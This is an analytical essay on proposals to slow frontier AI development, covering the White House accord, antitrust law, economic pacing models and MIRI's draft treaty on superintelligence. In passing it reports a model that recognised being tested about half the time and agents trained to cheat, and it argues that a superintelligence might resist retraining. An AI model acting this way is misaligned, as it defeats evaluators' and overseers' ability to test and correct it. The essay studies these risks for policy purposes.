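Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord does not limit how fast companies develop frontier AI. The signatories promised four layers of safety controls and audits, but face no penalty if they break the promise, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026).

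### What has happened since

Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It is using the time to protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to this work, and over 100 more will follow. Smaller experiments continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. It also released two frontier models in November, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

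The company is testing a shorter version of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 days.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. OpenAI agreed in September to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have let evaluators in but, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full access of an employee. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, asks who would choose the evaluators.

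OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer to improve its security and run more tests. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that the testers could not tell whether the model, GPT-6 Astra, was safe, partly because it recognised about half the time that they were testing it. OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards, so one company's carelessness could lead another to weaken its precautions.

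Neither the American nor the Chinese government has forced anyone to slow down. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a "HOAX". But according to Wiblin, 67% of American voters think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

AI companies that agree to slow frontier development may be breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pacing agreement could count as restricting output or slowing innovation.

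Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court replied that anyone who thought competition was too dangerous should take that argument to Congress.

Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law applies to AI. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created a legal problem for themselves by talking about slowing down. He says they could have talked about writing safety protocols together, which would have delayed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output and is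 lawful under a doctrine that allows restrictions necessary to a legitimate joint project.

A joint safety standard can also be illegal if it stops companies from doing better. The European Commission fined several carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do more than the law required. AI companies that agree on a minimum set of tests should therefore leave one another free to do more.

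Existing antitrust exemptions do not cover much of this. Holland & Knight says the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which softens antitrust rules for joint research, gives only partial protection. In 2014 the government reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that its statement does not settle whether they can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

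Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". David Sacks called the request a pretext for a cartel. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that no exemption was necessary because the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. He is probably right about sharing test methods, but a joint decision to delay model releases by six months would be much closer to what the Sherman Act forbids.

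Four subscribers to AI products have filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, arguing that a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions. They accept that AI needs to slow down for safety but object to doing so through private agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية* reports that their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

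Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of a contract to produce less, especially when the companies keep releasing new models. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, but it asked the government to act, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would reduce competition.

A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would not need to agree on anything with their rivals if Congress imposed a 60-day wait. The objection is serious for the second step of Amodei's September plan if companies carry it out by agreement, but not for the legislation he proposed in November. He acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would need government support.

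### What reducing the risk is worth

Economists estimate how much people value safety by observing the choices people make about small risks, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. A common US estimate is $10 million per statistical life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, and it counts only people alive today.

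The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk. A programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 to each person, and one that removed a hundredth would be worth $1,000, which is still about $340 billion across the United States. Nobody has measured how quickly the risk falls as spending rises, so Jones has to assume a rate, and his conclusion that large spending is justified depends on that assumption. Applying a figure based on small risks to individuals to an event that would kill everyone is also questionable.

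Jones's calculation is about spending, and a government could pay for much more safety research without slowing development. A tax on AI chips might fund some safety research and also slow development somewhat. Jones raises that possibility on his last page, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models how quickly businesses should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. The model assumes that society learns about the danger over time, but that some businesses cannot stop using the technology once a disaster has begun. Under these assumptions, businesses should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later if nothing goes wrong. A more productive technology can even justify slower adoption if the damage it could do grows with its productivity.

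Suppose that letting AI run power grids would save $10 billion a year, but there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $500 billion of irreversible damage. Waiting a year for a test that would reveal the flaw costs $10 billion and prevents $25 billion of expected damage. But if the flaw would show up only in use, waiting would not reveal it. Gan notes that in a 2025 paper by another economist, Joshua Gans, being able to learn from use is generally a reason to adopt AI faster. Both papers are about using AI, so they bear more directly on whether to let it run power grids than on when Anthropic should train its next model.

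### What the pacing models find

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published three papers on the speed of AI development in November 2026. All three use a scenario from the AI Futures Project that begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses top human experts in almost everything. At full speed, the scenario takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. The table compares four policies.

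| Policy in Gan's models | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 18 months | 75% |
| More computing power for safety research, taken from customers | 18 months | 51% |
| Safety research first, then development | At most 30 months | 8% |
| A common limit on capability research at all three companies | 69 months | 4.1% |

In the model, companies race because each wants to arrive first and bears only part of the danger it creates. If one company slows alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. Requiring all companies to use a quarter of their computing power for safety while they race would lower the risk only to 53.6%. Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

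He attributes most of the race to the prize for arriving first. But he set the strength of competition so that racing companies would devote half their computing power to capability research, as the scenario requires, so the model is not evidence that competition is really this strong. The model also leaves out the public, because its common limit is the one that would be best for the companies as a group.

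The third row relies on the growth of computing power. In the scenario, a company's computing power quadruples in a year. A company that spends the first year on safety can then repeat the full-speed schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for customers and more safety research. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

These results depend on how much a month of research improves safety. Gan assumes that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the danger of every later model by about 64%. He fitted this figure to the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured it. Without new safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as Gan's version of the monthly cap allows. On his assumption, a company would need at least 17 months of nothing but safety research to close that gap. If the research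 were half as productive, the company would need about 34 months, more than the 30 that Gan allows before a foreign rival might catch up.

The 75% is also a judgment. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the policy in the second row reduces it to 14%. The models show that a slowdown binding every company could be much more valuable than one company's restraint, but they cannot show that development is dangerous enough to need such a slowdown.

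### What a year's delay costs

A slowdown could lead to more deaths by delaying cures. A rough calculation, not taken from any of these papers, compares those deaths with the lives a slowdown could save. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI would prevent every death, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.3 billion people. The delay would therefore break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by 60 million divided by 8.3 billion, or about 0.7 percentage points.

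| Share of deaths the AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.7 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.36 percentage points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 percentage points |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 percentage points |

People who disagree about the risk will reach different conclusions from the same table. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Even removing all of that risk would not justify a one-year delay to an AI that would prevent every death. If the AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, removing a fifth of the risk would justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could accept a one-year delay even to the AI that would prevent every death, if the delay lowered the risk to 9.3%.

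The calculation counts all deaths equally, but many of the people who die each year are old. If they would otherwise have lived another 10 years, and the average victim of extinction another 45, the break-even point in the first row falls from 0.7 to about 0.16 percentage points. This adjustment does not apply if AI also cures ageing. Counting people not yet born would justify much longer delays, since extinction would prevent all their lives. The calculation also omits illness, income and the chance that AI would prevent other disasters, and including these would strengthen the case against delay.

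Delaying a model's training by a year does not necessarily delay its benefits by a year. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, patients may get a new drug only slightly later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom leans towards developing superintelligence quickly in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He leaves out future generations and compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die without superintelligence. Suppose people would live another 40 years without it and 1,400 years if it went well. Building it would then raise their remaining life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above about 97%.

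That comparison is between building superintelligence and never building it. On the narrower question of whether to wait another year, Bostrom's reasoning resembles the calculation above. Waiting is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk by more than the share of them who die in the meantime. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers have a real system to study. Amodei gives a similar reason for opposing a pause in 2023 and wanting a slowdown now. He compares studying the alignment of the 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

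### Whether too much regulation is the cheaper mistake

Katja Grace argues that regulating AI too much would do little harm compared with regulating it too little. She would clearly be right if only the worst outcomes mattered. A ten-year delay to an AI that would prevent a tenth of all deaths would result in about 60 million deaths, and extinction would kill nearly 140 times as many people. But the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of extinction by at least 0.7 percentage points over those ten years. Her claim therefore depends on how much the regulation would reduce that risk, which nobody has measured.

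One objection is that a temporary rule may become permanent. If developers must prove that a model is safe before a pause can end, the pause may never end, because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination. The regulator in Amodei's proposal could likewise keep extending the 60- to 90-day period. Congress could prevent this by limiting the number of extensions and making the law expire after, say, three years unless renewed.

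In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht worries about the opposite outcome, that pauses will fail politically and leave a worse climate for other AI policy. *contra leicht on ai pauses* replies that Leicht's own plan starts with transparency and outside audits but does not specify the "surgical" measures to follow. Anyone who thinks audits will reveal an urgent danger needs to know what those measures are.

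A delay may also not make anyone safer. Gan separates the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one. Slower development prolongs the first danger and reduces the second only if researchers learn something useful in the meantime. In his model, a delay can increase the total risk if researchers learn nothing about safety during it.

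A pause can have a similar effect if computers keep improving while training stops. When the pause ends, companies can make one large jump in capability instead of several small ones they could have studied. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes this "compute overhang" as a reason hardly anyone defended a simple six-month pause in a 2023 debate among people worried about AI.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" to get around the overhang. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make chips that can only run existing ones. The older chips would gradually go out of use. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, the researchers think a global pause could last a decade or more. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, write in Nautilus' *There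 is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that companies could still serve customers efficiently. The plan would reduce the overhang by making a sudden restart much harder, but this would also make the pause harder to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake.

The last objection is that careful developers would slow down and careless ones would catch up. A law that covers every American company addresses this in the United States, but not abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped completely. A single 90-day wait fits within that lead. Waits before every new generation could use it up, although companies could continue research with older models during each wait. Amodei wants to preserve the lead by keeping export controls on China.

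These objections show that too much regulation could also be irreversible. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* argues that heavy regulation would probably make extinction more likely in several ways. If so, either too much or too little regulation could be fatal. The asymmetry Grace describes is therefore a good argument for a short wait that binds every American frontier developer and expires unless Congress renews it. It is a much weaker argument for an open-ended pause, which would give a foreign rival time to take the lead and would cause more deaths if the danger is small.

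Anthropic's 14-day holds could provide some of the missing evidence. If its researchers repeatedly find and fix serious problems that ordinary testing would have missed, a longer wait might make models much safer. If they find nothing new in two weeks, Anthropic could try a 60-day hold on one model before Congress requires it for all models. The embedded evaluators should publish the results, because Anthropic has already taken a public position on what the results ought to show.

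## The proposed international ban on superintelligence

An open-ended pause that bound only American companies would let foreign rivals take the lead, so the AI safety community's strongest demand covers every country. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

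The first signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The total soon passed 50,000 (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter 65*). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists 15 current employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as signatories, but none of those companies' leaders. Peng Zhang, who runs the Chinese developer z.AI, did sign.

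### How the draft agreement would work

The statement leaves open how governments would enforce a ban. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft treaty that used principles from nuclear and chemical arms control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has since produced a much more detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with rules for training that depend on the amount of computation.

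| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

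The ban would apply to training runs that use at least a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's heaviest duties. Training DeepSeek-V3 again would be illegal, although people could keep using it. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with the same compute. Someone could therefore support the Superintelligence Statement and still think this draft bans far too much.

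To enforce the training limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) would have to be in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would be affected. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and would update the register at least every 90 days. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because a few companies dominate the supply chain.

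Inspectors at registered facilities could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work. They would switch off chips they could not check. If a country suspected a secret site, it could request a "challenge inspection", and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Without the ban on AI research, better algorithms would undermine the training limits. If they kept cutting the compute needed by a factor of three a year, then after three years 16 H100s could finish in 27 days a training run that now takes them two years.

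Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members without special permission. If one of them tried to build a superintelligence, members would normally impose sanctions first, and could then sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres as a last resort. The same measures could apply to a member that cheated.

### How likely disaster has to be

MIRI's draft starts from the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is now MIRI's president. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model behaves well in tests, but developers don't write the model's goals directly, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers. Developers can retrain a weak model that turns out to have the wrong goals, but a superintelligence might stop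 them from retraining it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control because developers can adjust every part of a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. The attack on Hugging Face provides evidence for both sides, since OpenAI had unintentionally trained its agents to cheat but could study the cause afterwards and try to remove it. Belrose and Pope's argument is weakest for a model capable enough to prevent its developers from investigating and correcting it.

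Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify the ban. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, though he considers the risk from present models low.

Whether a 10% risk is enough to justify the ban depends on what the ban would delay and for how long. By the rough calculation used earlier for a one-year delay, a 20-year ban would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 14 percentage points if superintelligence would otherwise prevent every death, and by 1.4 points if it would prevent a tenth of them. Removing the whole 10% risk would easily justify the ban in the second case, but not in the first. If the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38%, removing it would not justify a 20-year ban in either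 case, and would justify only about five years of delay in the second.

The draft would allow existing models and research on specialised medical AI, so it would delay only the cures that need more general AI. That makes the second case more realistic than the first. But the calculation leaves out the risk of war. If enforcing the ban added a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, the added chance over 20 years would be about 18%.

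Some people who think extinction is unlikely might still support a ban, for instance to prevent mass unemployment or AI-assisted biological attacks. Those dangers are a weaker reason for a ban than extinction is, because governments have less drastic ways to deal with them and could recover from mistakes.

### Whether China would join

A commentary in Mint makes the most common objection, that the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other to keep to any pause. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but they expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger. If a superintelligence would escape anyone's control, China would gain nothing by building it first. But a government that expects to control it has a strong reason to race, so agreement depends on both governments accepting much the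 same view of the risk.

Governments have made some progress. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Sharing incident reports is a much smaller step than letting foreign inspectors into data centres, but Scher and colleagues also want to begin with confidence-building and transparency.

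A broader version of the objection is that any regulation would hand victory to China. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that this claim rests on three false assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow innovation substantially, and that moving faster makes a country safer. Against the first, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

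That figure, from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, measures how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's. Chatbots that are equally pleasant to use can still differ greatly in their ability to hack. In hacking tests by the British institute AISI, the leading open models, which are Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Both measurements suggest that the American lead is short.

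Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Such a short lead weakens the case for sacrificing safety to preserve it, but it also weakens the case for an American ban that China doesn't join.

China's own rules are evidence against the claim that a country that regulates AI must fall behind. Since 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and they have still narrowed the gap with American companies. However, these rules mostly control what chatbots say and do not limit training. They suggest that a country can stay competitive under a law like California's SB 53, but they are weak evidence about the effects of a ban, which would deliberately stop frontier development.

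### Whether cheating could stay secret

Scher and colleagues think large data centres are easy to find because of their size and power use, but they are less sure about small ones. The table combines their judgments with the computing speed they assume for an H100.

| Hidden H100s | How hard to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | About 4 months | 3 × 10^24 |
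| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 × 10^25 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 3 × 10^27 |

A country could therefore break the rules with 1,000 hidden chips in less than two weeks. But after a year it would have used slightly less compute than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Matching the 10^27 FLOP that David Sacks attributes to today's leading models would take about 32 years. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, however, a country that waited three years could match today's leading models in little more than a year of training. Small-scale cheating is therefore tolerable only if the limits on research prevent such rapid improvement in algorithms.

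Nuclear arms control was in some ways easier than a ban on superintelligence would be, because making material for a bomb takes large plants and leaves physical traces. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and has over 1,400 cameras. In 1992 its samples from North Korea showed that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea later built a bomb anyway, so detecting violations does not always stop them.

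Biological weapons are much easier to hide. A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and the 1972 treaty banning such weapons does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from a senior scientist who defected in 1989.

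Data centres resemble nuclear facilities, since they are large, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers. Research on algorithms is closer to biological weapons research, because a small team can do some of it with ordinary equipment. MIRI's draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers, and the Soviet case suggests that this might expose more of the secret research than inspections would.

The challenge inspections in MIRI's draft have a serious weakness. They need the consensus of an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft should copy that rule, although both countries could also use their own spies and satellites to check on each other.

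Someone breaking the ban might not need a secret site. If inspectors missed 1% of the work in a registered data centre with 100,000 chips, its owner would have the equivalent of 1,000 hidden chips. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would hinder training more than running a finished model because training needs faster connections. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and reinforcing its successes. Most of the computation in such training goes into running the model, so slow cables may be less of an obstacle than they were.

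The use of existing models could also become a problem. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought those models could do little to advance AI research on their own. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic has since reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. If existing models can advance AI research, inspectors would have to know what each one was working on, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new model.

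Enforcement is more plausible against a weak country than a strong one. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for military action are attacks on Iraq and Iran, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Bombing a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. Attacks can also backfire. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more effort into a secret weapons programme. Only countries that joined the agreement would have promised not to retaliate against a justified attack.

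### Surveillance and free speech

The ban would mainly restrict the civil liberties of researchers and the owners of computing clusters. Officials could interview researchers and track where they worked, and the United States and China could place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials might have to monitor many of these attendees to be confident that none was doing forbidden work.

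If a hospital wanted to train a model on its patients' scans with 10^23 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the code and could examine the data, unless the hospital received an exemption. The draft forbids the inspectors to take data away and requires a record of what they looked at. A patient might still object to a foreign government's inspector seeing the scans.

The ban on research would also cover publishing and teaching it. Scher and colleagues point to American law on nuclear secrets, which treats some information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works outside government. Whether that law is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Courts later treated encryption software as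 speech, so a ban on publishing training methods would face a serious challenge.

A hostile commentary in Dossier calls the whole arrangement "tyranny". That exaggerates the effect of the chip register, since most people will never own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. The criticism is much fairer when applied to the limits on research. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only because they think the ban would fail without it.

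### Whether a sudden jump would follow

In September 2023 Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. She said the compute overhang would let companies make a large jump when the pause ended. She also worried that safety researchers would have only weak models to study in the meantime and might learn little about the powerful ones that came next.

The jump at the end of a ban could be enormous if the ban covered only large training runs. If a dollar bought twice as much computing every two years and algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the same budget would buy almost 2 million times as much effective computing after ten years. If chips stopped improving and algorithms became only 10% more efficient each year, it would buy 2.6 times as much. MIRI's draft aims for something like the second case by restricting research and allowing limits on chip production. Its answer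 to Belrose therefore depends on the most intrusive parts of the agreement. A milder ban would do less damage to free speech but could end in a more dangerous jump.

Her point about safety research is harder to answer. Researchers could keep studying existing models, which are much more capable than those of 2023. But if dangerous behaviour appears only in more powerful models, decades of research on the old ones might not prepare anyone for it.

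### Who would hold power, and for how long

Like Howard, Pope warned in 2023 that regulation could concentrate power over AI even further. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each veto decisions that affect everyone else. American and Chinese companies could keep selling the best existing models while nobody else could legally train a comparable one.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, a ban would create a powerful international authority long before there was anything to prevent.

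The ban might also outlast the danger. Scher and colleagues would lift it after safety researchers had solved alignment problems for years and experts agreed that the methods worked. Experts may never agree, because nobody could test the methods on a superintelligence. The draft provides for a review every three years, but any change requires consensus on the executive council, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force for its own reasons.

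The ban seems at least as likely to collapse early as to last forever, and history has more examples of early collapse. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. If either large power withdrew from the AI agreement, the other would probably start building superintelligence too.

### The split over Anthropic

With no international ban in place, the two camps Tegmark describes disagree sharply about Anthropic. One camp is trying to win the race to superintelligence, and the other is trying to stop it.

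The dispute became much more public on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". At least 80 people, including Max Tegmark, had signed it by the time The National covered it in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Soares and Krueger, who both want a halt, also signed.

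But not all the signatories want a ban. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that they include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The list is good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they support a treaty.

Some of the charges are easy to check. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate. Its share-sale documents describe a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next. The Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York.

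Before the statement appeared, Dario Amodei had responded to similar criticism. According to thezvi, he pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53, delayed the release of Mythos and refused to sell to Chinese-owned companies. These decisions cost Anthropic money, but they do not refute the charge that it is speeding up the race, because a company that is more careful than its rivals can still push them to move faster.

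Both sides could support an agreement that bound everyone. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote publicly that developers continue partly because they believe they are racing less responsible competitors. A ban that inspectors could verify would remove that reason. If Anthropic's leaders opposed such a ban even after China had agreed to it, their critics' suspicions would seem much more justified.

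### Tests of verification

Governments could test much of MIRI's plan without signing a treaty. One team could hide clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips, and another could look for them using only the powers the draft treaty would give it. If the searchers found nine out of ten 1,000-chip clusters within three months, large-scale cheating would be very risky. If they missed half, a treaty would have to rely much more on limiting research.

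A second trial should take place inside a registered data centre. Its operators would mix a small amount of secret training with ordinary work, and inspectors would try to detect it. The secret training should use as little as 1% of the chips, since that is enough to matter in a large centre and detecting a 20% share would prove little. The trial should include training that consists mostly of running the model, because inspectors are most likely to miss that kind.

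The limits on research need testing too. Ten small teams could each get 16 H100s and a year to find ways of training models with less compute. If several of them found a threefold improvement that also worked for large models, people could probably evade a ban, however well governments tracked chips. If none did, controlling large clusters might slow research enough by itself, and governments could drop much of the ban on publishing.

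The United States and China could then each open one commercial data centre to the other's inspectors for six months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chips that can securely report their own use would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would need regular access to data centres, so a government that refused to open even one commercial site would be very unlikely to accept the full agreement.
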